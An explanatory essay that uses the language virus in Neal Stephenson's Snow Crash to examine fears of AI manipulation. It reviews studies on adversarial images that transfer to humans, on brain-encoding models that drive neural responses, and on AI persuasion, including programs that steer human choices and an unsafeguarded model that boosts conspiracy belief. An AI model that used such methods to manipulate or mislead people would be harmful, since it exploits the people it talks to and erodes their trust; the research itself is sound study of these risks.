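# The language virus in Neal Stephenson's Snow Crash as a metaphor for AI manipulation

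## How does the virus in Snow Crash work, and how did it enter the discussion of AI?

*Snow Crash* (1992) is a science-fiction novel by the American writer Neal Stephenson. In the novel, the human brain executes ancient Sumerian much as a processor executes machine code, and a virus makes modern people susceptible to the language again. The book gave the technology industry the word "Metaverse", Stephenson's name for a shared virtual world, and some of its readers built technology modeled on it, including Google Earth, according to one of that program's co-founders. The language virus has been less influential, but people who worry about what a very capable AI might do to human minds use it to illustrate the worst case, in which a string of words or a pattern of pixels takes a person over. This use of the metaphor merges several things that Stephenson kept separate, and the differences matter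 when judging how much of it could be real.

### A language the brain executes

Hiro Protagonist, the hero and a freelance hacker, gets most of his theory of the virus from the files of a researcher named Lagos. He discusses it with the Librarian, a reference program, in long scenes that a personal website reposted in 2014 as *The nam-shub of Enki*. He gives his fullest account late in the book, when he briefs three allies before a raid.

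Hiro explains that people have two kinds of language in their heads. One is the kind they learn, such as English or Tagalog, which patterns the brain as they learn it. The other is rooted in the brain's "deep structures", the circuits that everyone shares and that a brain must have before it can learn any language. In his account, people who speak in tongues are speaking this deeper language. He claims that it can also take input. "Under the right conditions", spoken words or visual symbols can bypass the higher language functions and sink into the brainstem. He compares this to someone breaking into the core of a computer. The owners can't do anything about it because they control the machine through a higher level that the intruder has already overridden.

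In the novel, Sumer's priests governed through this input channel, using spoken programs called *me* for everything from baking bread to waging war. A priest-king, the *en*, kept the *me* on clay tablets in the temple. Someone who wanted bread went to the temple, took in the bread-making *me* and carried out its steps. Hiro calls each *me* a virus because people who could bake lived better, had more children and passed the program on. Almost nobody could write a new *me*, but Enki, the *en* of the city of Eridu, could. Hiro describes him as a hacker and the first fully conscious human being.

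Enki decided that his society was stuck, and he composed a nam-shub, a spoken text that changes how the hearer's brain works. The nam-shub of Enki spread along the same routes as the *me* and left its hearers unable to understand Sumerian, so the *me* stopped working. Hiro admits that some people probably starved, and the rest had to think for themselves and make up new languages. This is the novel's version of the Tower of Babel, which it presents as a rescue. Languages that have nothing in common stop an infection from spreading between their speakers, much as a prairie is far more robust than a field of corn, which one infection can destroy.

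L. Bob Rife, a Texan who owns the world's fiber-optic network, wants to undo that rescue. Lagos had sold him a more modest idea, a way to keep control of company information once it was in his programmers' brains. *Deuteronomy Comix*, a review in the journal *Postmodern Culture*, reads this as extending the logic of property from the information on Rife's hard disks to the information in his employees' heads. Rife soon wanted a whole population that would run *me* he had written, so he paid for the excavation of Eridu to learn Enki's craft and hid the tablet with the nam-shub so that nobody could use it against him. The attacker in *Snow Crash* is a human media owner with commercial motives, while the book's most developed piece of software, the Librarian, answers questions and has trouble with analogies.

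### The drug, the bitmap and the spoken command

In the novel, "Snow Crash" is the name of both a street drug and an image file, neither of which conveys orders to anyone.

The drug is blood serum from infected people, chemically processed and mixed with cocaine. It carries a virus that Hiro calls Asherah, after the goddess whose cult once spread it. The virus lodges in the nervous system, as herpes does, and alters the DNA of brain cells. Rife's missionaries inject it into people in poor countries under the pretense of vaccinating them. In rich countries, where people are already vaccinated and would refuse injections from missionaries, his organization sells it as a drug. Hiro says nobody has studied the virus's effects, except perhaps Rife, but he thinks it brings the ancient tongue closer to the surface and makes people more susceptible to *me*.

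The orders come by voice. Rife has assembled about a million refugees and converts on the Raft, a floating city lashed together around his private aircraft carrier. Some of them have radio receivers surgically implanted in their skulls and wired to the brainstem. Rife broadcasts a *me*, and each person with a receiver acts as a local *en* and passes it to the people nearby. Hiro estimates that one receiver per hundred people is enough.

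The novel does not make infection a strict requirement for a command to work on someone, though retellings often assume it does. Hiro calls the virus a "promoter or enhancer" of Rife's religion. He says everyone is open to catchy ideas to some degree, and infection makes a person "a whole lot more susceptible". He does treat joining the cult as a first step: "Once he converts you to his religion, he can control you with me." Rife's control over the Raft therefore depends on long preparation with missionaries, needles, a church and brain surgery before the big command.

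The virus also spreads through an image file. In a Metaverse nightclub, Hiro's friend Da5id Meier, a celebrated programmer, tears open a free sample. A crude animated woman appears, murmurs in his ear in a language he does not recognize, and unrolls a scroll before him. It shows static, a fixed pattern of a few hundred thousand black and white pixels. Da5id looks dazed, recovers, and jokes that he could not have read it anyway because he is not a computer. Minutes later his voice fills with noise, his avatar breaks into shards, and the club's security programs throw him out. When Hiro next sees him, Da5id is in the hospital, producing a long stream of short syllables.

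The bitmap could hurt Da5id because he is a hacker. Lagos explains to Hiro that learning binary code grows new pathways in a hacker's brain, until "the software becomes part of the hardware". He compares learning a language to burning code into a memory chip that accepts data only once. Someone who never learned binary lacks the pathways through which the pattern enters. The pattern destroys the victim's mind rather than steering it. This suits Rife, who wants hackers frightened rather than obedient, because their work is creative and a person running a *me* cannot do it.

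The remedies also differ. When the nam-shub of Enki is broadcast to the Raft, it jams the neurons that process the old tongue and frees people there from Rife's control. Hiro knows of no antidote to the bitmap. Near the end, he stops a copy aimed at a huge Metaverse audience by intercepting the image before anyone sees it.

People who use the novel as a metaphor tend to leave out both sets of conditions. In their version, the virus takes over anyone who hears the words or sees the picture, even without an infection, a church or training in binary.

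### Where the idea came from

That simplified version is closer to "BLIT", a 1988 story by the British writer David Langford, than to *Snow Crash*. Langford imagined basilisks, images that harm whoever looks at them. A man with a stencil and spray paint can put one on a wall, and passers-by need only see it to die, whatever they know or believe, because it exploits a flaw in human minds in general. The basilisk lets its maker kill people but not control them. The popular idea of a Snow Crash attack therefore seems to combine Langford's idea that the attack works on anyone who sees it with Stephenson's idea that its victims obey.

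Stephenson has said that the title comes from the early Macintosh, which could write gibberish into the screen's bitmap when it crashed, leaving something like the static on a broken television. He has also named Julian Jaynes's *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) as a main influence. Jaynes, a psychologist, proposed that people in the early civilizations lacked introspection and obeyed hallucinated voices, which they took for gods. Hiro's Sumerians, whom he calls "ears with bodies attached", are like Jaynes's people, except that they follow a set of program-like instructions. Fiction had treated language as a virus even before Jaynes's book. *believing in the disease*, an essay in *Culture Machine*, places the novel in a line of virus stories that goes back to William Burroughs and the extraterrestrial language viruses of *The Ticket That Exploded*.

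Scholarship offers little support for the premise. The Librarian partly concedes this when he tells Hiro that no later language descends from Sumerian and that modern linguists cannot see that it was superior. Assyriologists, who study ancient Mesopotamia, treat Sumerian as an ordinary human language with no known relatives. The Librarian calls its way of building words from strings of small units very unusual, but Turkish and Finnish words are also built this way. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky posit an inborn capacity for grammar, which others dispute, but a capacity for learning languages is not a language in which anyone could be given orders.

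### Infection without understanding

Beyond the novel's history, the literary critic Walter Benn Michaels objected more fundamentally that Stephenson turns language into code and discards its meaning. In *The Shape of the Signifier*, he pointed out that much of the plot depends on erasing the difference between hackers and their computers, so that looking at code does to the person what receiving it does to the machine. But people don't catch a virus by understanding it or stay healthy by misunderstanding it. If a bitmap and a blood sample both count as speech, then the effect of speech no longer depends on its meaning.

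The complaint is part of a larger one that Michaels (2002) made in *Posthistoricism*. He argued that after the Cold War, writers of quite different politics stopped seeing conflict as a matter of what people believe and began to see it as a matter of what people are. People with rival beliefs can think each other mistaken, but no one can think that of a virus.

This reading seems right for the bitmap but fits Rife's religion less well. The church wins converts through television shows, pamphlets and missionaries, and Hiro thinks it succeeds because hardly anyone is used to thinking about religion or able to argue about it. On his account, converts reason poorly about what the church tells them, but they are still responding to its meaning.

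Michaels's point leads to a distinction that the AI discussion needs, between bypassing influence and persuasion. *Bypassing influence* affects a person whether or not they understand the input. *Persuasion* changes what someone believes or does through content they understand. Manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons, is usually persuasion in this sense. For example, the victim of a swindle has to follow the swindler's story.

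Translation is a rough test for telling the two apart. A good speech keeps much of its force in another language, but rearranging the bitmap's pixels would turn it into ordinary static. Stephenson uses the same test in the plot. When the Librarian recites the nam-shub of Enki in English, Hiro hears a story about a god who confused human speech, and his brain is unaffected. Lagos believed that the original caused the confusion the translation describes.

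The defenses also differ. Someone facing persuasion can ask for evidence, consult a friend or sleep on it. The only protection against an input that bypasses reasoning is to keep it out, so Lagos tells Hiro, "Just don't stare into any bitmaps."

### From the novel to AI

If a machine that understands the brain better than any neuroscientist took Rife's place, the novel would be a story about AI. Alex Hern mentioned the novel in an April 2024 *Guardian* column on cognitohazards, which are things that harm people merely by being perceived. An essay on LessWrong, a forum for writing about AI risk, argues that the greatest fear of AI often rests on the presumption that a superintelligence could predict or program an individual, and eventually a whole civilization. It ties this fear to "mind-controlling images, sounds, or symbols" like those in Stephenson's novel.

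The essay proposes unpredictability as a defense and roughly estimates the effort an attacker would need, using computer scientists' notation for how the work in a task grows. Persuading a like-minded group takes a fixed effort, O(1), however many people are in it, because the same few videos or essays convince them all. Persuading *n* eccentrics takes effort proportional to *n*, since each needs individual attention. If every eccentric also holds several contradictory belief systems, the effort multiplies again. The argument recalls Hiro's prairie. But it applies only to persuasion, so it doesn't address the fear the essay begins with, of an attack like the bitmap, which affected Da5id regardless of his beliefs.

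That slide is easy to make because people use the Snow Crash virus to stand for at least three separate worries. The first is that some inputs might do to a brain what adversarial examples do to a neural network, which misreads them because they have been slightly and deliberately altered. The second is superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion clearly stronger than the best human persuaders achieve under the same conditions. The third is memetic hazards, which are harmful ideas that lead the people who hold them to pass them on.

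The fictional virus has six properties, though no single route in the novel has all of them. Each of those worries can be compared with these six properties.

1. It bypasses understanding. Da5id takes the bitmap for noise, and it works anyway.
2. It works after brief exposure. Da5id looks at the scroll for about as long as Hiro needs to walk around a table. Hiro, who is also a hacker, catches only a glimpse at the end and comes to no harm.
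3. It works on nearly anyone in the exposed group. Lagos says that all hackers are vulnerable to the bitmap, and Rife counts on the whole Raft to obey.
4. It gives the attacker specific control. Only the spoken *me* do this; the bitmap just destroys.
5. It spreads. The biological virus passes through blood, sex and breast milk, and the *me* pass from one speaker to the next.
6. A counter-text can undo it. The nam-shub of Enki frees the Raft from Rife's commands, though it offers nothing to a hacker who has seen the bitmap.

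## Can a sight or sound take control of a person without being understood?

Nobody has found a picture or sound that affects people in general the way the bitmap affects Da5id, let alone one that makes them obey. Some AI researchers still take the idea seriously because artificial neural networks turned out to have a roughly similar weakness, and experiments have since found a very weak form of it in people.

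### How an adversarial example works

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture as numbers and puts out a probability for each label it knows, such as "bear" or "truck". Changing one pixel slightly changes those probabilities slightly. Someone who has the network's parameters, the internal numbers that fix its behavior, can calculate for every pixel at once whether brightening or darkening it would make "truck" more likely. The attacker makes all of these tiny changes, recalculates, and repeats. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, write the task as finding the altered image $X_{adv}$ that minimizes

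$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid X_{adv})$$

while the largest change to any pixel value stays at a fixed limit, ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε can be as low as 2.

Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A color image 256 pixels on a side contains 196,608 numbers, and the changes to them all push the network's output in the same direction. The network then labels a picture of a bear as a truck with high confidence, even though a person still sees a bear under what looks like faint grain.

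This method requires the network's parameters, and nobody has the parameters of a brain. An attack on people is conceivable only because adversarial examples transfer. An image that fools one network often fools another with a different design or different training data, and an image made to fool several networks at once is more likely to fool one the attacker has never had access to.

### From networks to people

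In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein named targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He sometimes lost two hours to scrolling through Twitter, even though he considered its algorithm very crude and it only rearranged existing posts. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, sound and text generated live for his particular brain. As evidence that such precise control of a neural system is possible, he cited adversarial examples, in which a slight change to an image can make a classifier give whatever answer the attacker wants.

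This argument has a gap even before we consider the data. The feed he feared would consist of things he watches and understands, so it would count as persuasion in the sense used here, but his evidence concerns patterns that people take for noise. Still, experiments can test whether the noise affects people at all, and he had helped to run two such studies.

In the 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashing random patterns that interrupted the brain's processing of the image. They then pressed a button to choose between "cat" and "dog", or in other sessions "spider" and "snake" or "broccoli" and "cabbage". The team had designed the alterations to fool ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of the human eye, and had set ε at 32, large enough for people to notice. People made more mistakes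 on the altered pictures than on the originals. They mostly also made more mistakes than when the team added the same alteration upside down, so reduced image quality alone did not explain the effect. In another test, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an airplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and they chose the targeted answer more than half the time. The alterations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

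Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what looks like the same experiment, with matching numbers of participants, and put the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit and showed participants two altered versions of one photograph side by side. For example, participants might see an omelet altered toward "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and choose which looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments, and their choices tended to match the networks', even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2. In one of the three, the researchers asked about both targets for the same pair of images, and the answers changed depending on the target, which would not have happened if people were just picking the cleaner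 picture.

Sohl-Dickstein put the bias at only 2 to 3 percent for the smallest alterations. In 1,000 two-way choices, that means about 520 or 530 in the attacker's favor, compared with about 500 if the alteration had no effect. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 16, so an experimenter with only 1,000 answers could easily miss the effect. A person who followed the alteration on 4 trials in 100 and guessed at random on the other 96 would average 52 percent. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same kind of choice to a neural network that had played no part in making the images. It chose the attacker's answer on 85.3 percent of trials, which is equivalent to following the alteration on about 71 trials in 100 and guessing on the rest.

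The participants also had almost no other basis for choosing, since the omelet did not look like a cat in either version. When the researchers asked directly what a single altered picture showed, people made few errors, even with ε at 16. The alterations influenced an otherwise arbitrary choice but changed little about what people saw. The researchers worry about scale, because an effect too weak to matter for one person could be dependable across a population, and software can produce such images automatically. They did not test whether an alteration could make a politician look more trustworthy. Any such effect would have to compete with the politician's expression, reputation and party.

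Earlier work on other kinds of adversarial images gave reason to doubt even this much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people's agreement with networks was weak, varied a great deal between people and images, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. With tighter controls, agreement fell to nearly chance. The paired photographs address part of that criticism, but an effect of 2 points does little to refute the general view that people and networks respond very differently.

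### Bigger changes and longer games

Larger alterations have a large effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made their alterations using networks trained on adversarial examples until small changes no longer altered their output. To change the output of such a network, an attacker has to alter something more substantial in the picture. The researchers capped the total change at a distance of 30 in pixel space, where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. At that cap, pixel values change by roughly 20 levels on average, at least ten times the smallest alterations in the omelet experiments.

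People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. When the researchers altered the pictures as much as the study allowed, about 90 percent of answers failed to name the original animal, and 60 percent named the one the researchers had chosen in advance, compared with about 11 percent expected by chance. Random noise of the same size and alterations made with an ordinary neural network had almost no effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

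This surprises anyone who thought human vision was stable against changes of that size, but it is much less like the bitmap in Snow Crash than one might think from the numbers. The altered photograph of a dog contains visible, bird-like features, and people who call it a bird are reporting what it looks like. The method is closer to forging a likeness with very little alteration than to giving a command, and a person who mistakes the dog for a bird still decides what to do next.

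Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to influence people's choices directly. In their first game, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiley face if they had won. Before each pick, a program decided which squares would win. It had to give each square exactly 25 wins over the game, and its goal was to make people prefer one of them. It assigned the favored square's wins to turns when the player was likely to pick that square, and the other square's wins to turns when the player was unlikely to pick it. People picked the favored square 70 percent of the time.

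In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By changing only the order of the shapes, the program raised the average number of mistakes in 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7. The third was an investment game in which the program played the partner who receives the money. It made generous repayments early, cut them once the player trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. A version with a different goal used the same skills to even out the two players' earnings.

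A shift of 20 points is much larger than any the faint image alterations produced, and it involved no hidden pattern. The players understood every smiley face and every repayment, and they drew reasonable conclusions from evidence that the program had arranged to mislead them. This is an old kind of manipulation, which the researchers compare to the work of advertisers and confidence tricksters.

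Their method of building it was new. They trained one network on records of 484 people playing the game until it could predict human choices, then trained the attacking program against that stand-in before using it on people. The attack depended heavily on the quality of the stand-in. The attacking program got the human stand-in to choose the favored square 76 percent of the time, while a program trained against a standard learning algorithm did so only 58 percent of the time.

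### The argument over "Trojan Sky"

Evidence about today's methods cannot settle what a far more capable attacker might find, and people who worry about takeover by image are mostly thinking of such an attacker. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, published a short story about one in 2025. In "Trojan Sky", the night sky has become a screen whose moving patterns overwrite the mind of anyone who watches for long enough. The patterns resemble Langford's basilisks, except that they serve an attacker's purpose. Most victims stagger about, babbling and gesturing in ways that can capture other people. The narrator, apparently immune, joins a village leader's research into the victims' language. Both turn out to be victims of a subtler type, and their research serves the attackers.

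Readers argued in the comments about whether a sight or sound could take control of a person without being understood. The main argument that it could was about bandwidth. By one commenter's figures, vision carries about 8 million bits of information per second into the brain, while deliberate behavior carries only about 10 bits per second out. Every change of mind is a physical change in the brain, and light entering the eye starts a cascade of physical changes. So, the argument goes, some possible sequence of images should push neurons into a new pattern of behavior and keep them there.

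The figures are an upper limit on how much an attacker could send, but they don't show that the brain contains anything that would act on the message. The gap could even point the other way, by reflecting how much the brain discards between the eye and the hand. The commenter also claimed less than the story does, suggesting that taking someone over might require minutes of strange images and that an input that seemed normal could probably do no more than highly optimized advertising. Ngo, too, said the attack in the story was clumsy because it is hard to overwrite a mind with a brief visual stimulus.

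A skeptical commenter answered that no such pattern is known, and that researchers would recognize one. They can measure the similarity of two images pixel by pixel, without relying on anyone's eyes, and the pictures that people confuse tend to be similar by those measures too. Even if a pattern worked on one person, it would probably fail on another, or on the same person at a different angle or in a different mood. Images also seem to influence behavior through what they look like. An advertisement showing a cold drink affects people much as a cold drink would. An attacker limited to what an image looks like can convey far less than 8 million bits per second.

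The most interesting objection is that people would tend to recognize an attack broad enough to work on strangers. Adversarial examples that work across many different networks tend to look reasonable to people as well. Elsayed and colleagues describe a cat picture altered so that networks call it a computer even when it is rotated or rescaled, and the altered picture has visibly computer-like features. An image that fools systems with very different wiring must be using features that anything good at seeing would respond to, rather than a quirk of one system, and people can generally see those features. The results of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo fit this well, since the alterations that influenced people most contained recognizable animal parts.

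Another commenter borrowed a distinction from computer security, where engineers try to keep the data a system processes separate from the commands that tell it what to do. A photograph on a phone is data, but a flaw in the program that decodes images occasionally lets a specially built file hide instructions among the pixels and take over the phone. On this view, advertising and propaganda are data. The brain interprets them on its own terms and in pursuit of its own goals, even if it reaches foolish conclusions. Ngo's patterns act as commands, because the victim's brain no longer processes a snake's markings as a snake's markings. Language models don't separate data from commands well, which is why prompt injection works on them.

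The commenter asked for real examples of inputs that reach the command side in people, and suggested very low sound, around 19 cycles per second, as the best candidate. Some people report feeling it as dread, though the evidence is thin. Others suggested cults and hypnosis, but both resemble Rife's church more than the bitmap. A cult watches its members, adapts to them and controls much of what they hear for months, and hypnosis works through instructions that the subject understands and has agreed to follow.

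### Predicting and driving brain activity

The argument from transfer applies only to attackers who must practice on stand-ins that differ from the target. An attacker with an accurate model of one person's brain could skip that step. Researchers are building early versions of such models, called brain-encoding models, which predict measured brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. The measurements usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of how hard each part of the brain is working.

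In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) showed that such a model can also be used to choose sentences that produce a desired brain response. They recorded responses to 1,000 varied sentences in the language network, the set of brain areas that respond to language, and built a model that predicted the strength of the response to each sentence. They then used the model to select new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response, and these worked as predicted in people whose data had not gone into the model. They call this noninvasive control of neural activity. The strength of the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, and nothing in the result suggests that readers came to believe or want anything in particular.

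Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, aimed at much smaller targets. They fitted models to brain scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. For a given voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, a language model summarized what seemed to activate it in a phrase such as "food preparation", then wrote a story with a paragraph on that theme. Activity rose in 41 of the 51 voxels they targeted, by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations. Here, too, the text had its effect through its meaning, since a paragraph about cooking activated tissue that responds to cooking.

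The same researchers also tried something closer to Stephenson's idea, using words to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity. They chose an arbitrary pattern, a checkerboard of high and low activity in the prefrontal cortex, and gave it to a decoder, a program that reconstructs what a person heard from a brain scan. The decoder processed the checkerboard as if it came from a real brain and produced the text most likely to have caused it. ChatGPT made the text more coherent, and a volunteer then read it in the scanner. The text did not consistently produce the checkerboard. The researchers suspect that it was too odd for their model to handle and that no brain may be able to take on that pattern. This first attempt used only one volunteer and a couple of stories, which is too little to show that the approach can't work.

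Better models are coming. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts activity across the brain from video, sound and text. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, but the main training data were about 450 hours from just 25 of them. The rest mostly served to test the model on new people. On the cleanest dataset, the model's predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, about twice as high as a typical individual's own scan did. They therefore accounted for roughly a sixth of the variation in that average response. The researchers could also tune the model to a new person with at most an hour of scans, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data.

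These models predict blood flow in the brain, which is of limited use to an attacker who wants to control what people believe or do. A single voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different states of those neurons produce the same blood flow. "The vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is dangerous" are about equally long, grammatical and unsurprising, so they should drive the language network to a similar degree. Which one readers accept depends on what they already remember and whom they trust, and a regional average reveals little about either. Actions are even harder to predict from blood flow because they depend on decisions that unfold over time. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* notes that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive receiver and does not model decisions or actions. The program that Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built steered people's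 choices using a model of human behavior, without any brain data.

### Flashing lights

Flickering light and certain high-contrast patterns can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, whether or not they understand what they see. These images can make large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire in step, and the synchronized firing can spread into a seizure. Music can also trigger seizures in a very small number of people.

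The best-known case is an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that aired in Japan on December 16, 1997. During an explosion scene, the screen alternated between red and blue about 12 times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took some 685 viewers to the hospital, most of them children. Some had seizures, including children who had never had one before, and many others had headaches, nausea or blurred vision. People have also used the effect as a weapon. In 2016, someone sent a flashing image over Twitter to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, and it gave him a seizure.

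Flashing images bypass understanding and work within seconds, as Stephenson's virus does, but they lack the other four of its six properties. Photosensitive epilepsy affects roughly one person in several thousand, and the *Pokémon* episode left the great majority of its millions of viewers unharmed. An attacker can cause a seizure but can't control what the victim thinks or does afterward. A flicker at 12 cycles per second carries almost no information, so it could hardly specify a behavior. The flicker does not spread by itself, although Japanese news programs caused further cases that evening by replaying the scene. No second image reverses a seizure, which usually ends by itself within a few minutes.

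The practical defense has been to keep the input out, as Lagos recommends. Broadcasting guidelines in Japan and Britain now limit screen flashes to about three a second in most cases, and software can check a program before it airs. This is feasible because the dangerous patterns are simple and doctors know what they look like.

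## Can AI persuade people so well that they cannot resist?

AI models now change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than expert human persuaders. They are still far from irresistible, since about half of the people who start out opposed remain unconvinced, and most of the effect on political opinions wears off within a year. The most serious harm on record has come from conversations that went on for weeks, often without anyone trying to persuade anyone.

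### Strong or irresistible

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *The Economist* that year that AI had hacked the operating system of civilization, by which he meant language, since laws, money and religions depend on stories that people tell one another. He worries about who writes a culture's stories over many years, and that worry applies even if people can resist AI in any single conversation.

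In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered a more extreme possibility, an "Imperius Curse" (named after a spell in the Harry Potter books) that makes its target grant a request or adopt an entire ideology. He presumed it would not work on humans. He thought it might work on AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and try inputs on it until one works. He expected ordinary persuasion tools to improve gradually and thought even small gains would matter.

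Two LessWrong posts from 2023 came closer to the novel by claiming that the human mind has "zero days", a term for software flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed them. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* says that any evolved mind has such flaws, and that companies that record the behavior of huge numbers of people can find them by trial and error. The main example, from *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, is rather ordinary. People shy away from ideas they associate with low-status people, so a manipulator can discredit an idea by getting such people to promote it.

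One commenter replied that AI doesn't need an undiscovered flaw, because demagogues and cult leaders already have methods that work, and a chatbot could apply them to each person individually. The commenter also thought the software comparison was misleading, because software companies patch known flaws, but Mussolini's methods still work a century later.

Superhuman persuasion could still be far from irresistible. Irresistible persuasion would have to work on nearly everyone, including people who start out opposed and know someone is trying to change their mind. An AI could persuade better than any human and still fail with most listeners, just as a company's best salesperson may fail with most customers.

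### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most demanding comparison of human and AI persuaders so far, testing them on 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours for research, and could win £1,000.

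The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. The researchers estimated a separate score for each of 275 human persuaders, and none was higher than the AI average. In a further experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

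Altman's forecast has therefore come true for short text conversations between strangers. But the AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. A political campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the AI would keep its advantage in practice. However, the tie is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI wins by exploiting a hidden flaw in the listener, since exploiting such a flaw should also work with shorter, slower replies.

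### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their persuasiveness. It isn't clear why persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

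*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, points the same way. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts for each reply from a small model that can run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a leading commercial model.

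Personal targeting added less than 1 point, whichever method the researchers used. This seems to conflict with a well-known 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites two of its figures: a 64.4 percent success rate for GPT-4 when it had personal details about its opponent, and odds of persuasion 81.2 percent higher than for a human without such details. These appear to be the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4 percent. The figure describes how often the AI did better than a human, not how many people changed their minds. The larger trial is a better guide to the effect of targeting, because this comparison changes both the persuader and the personal details and so can't separate their effects.

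Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the most persuasive setups of 2025, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied.

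Trials on conspiracy theories show that the same method can persuade people of both true and false claims. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points out of 100 in the first study and 12.3 in the second, compared with people who discussed something else. In the first study, the drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI claims they checked as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

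*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Meagan Phelan explained in the publisher's notice that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, which still show that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the effect lasted two months.

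In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory among people who were unsure about it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, and a second conversation correcting the false claims left people less convinced than they had been at the start.

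### How many people out of 100?

An average shift of 10 points on a scale can mean that everybody moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot, so a yes-or-no measure is easier to interpret. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured the share of Americans who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Support was 20.3 percentage points higher after a chatbot argued for the policy than after an unrelated video. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points.

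The chatbot persuades about 20 of every 100 people who talk to it to support the policy. The video would have persuaded 13 or 14, about 7 fewer. The other 80 either already agreed or remained unconvinced.

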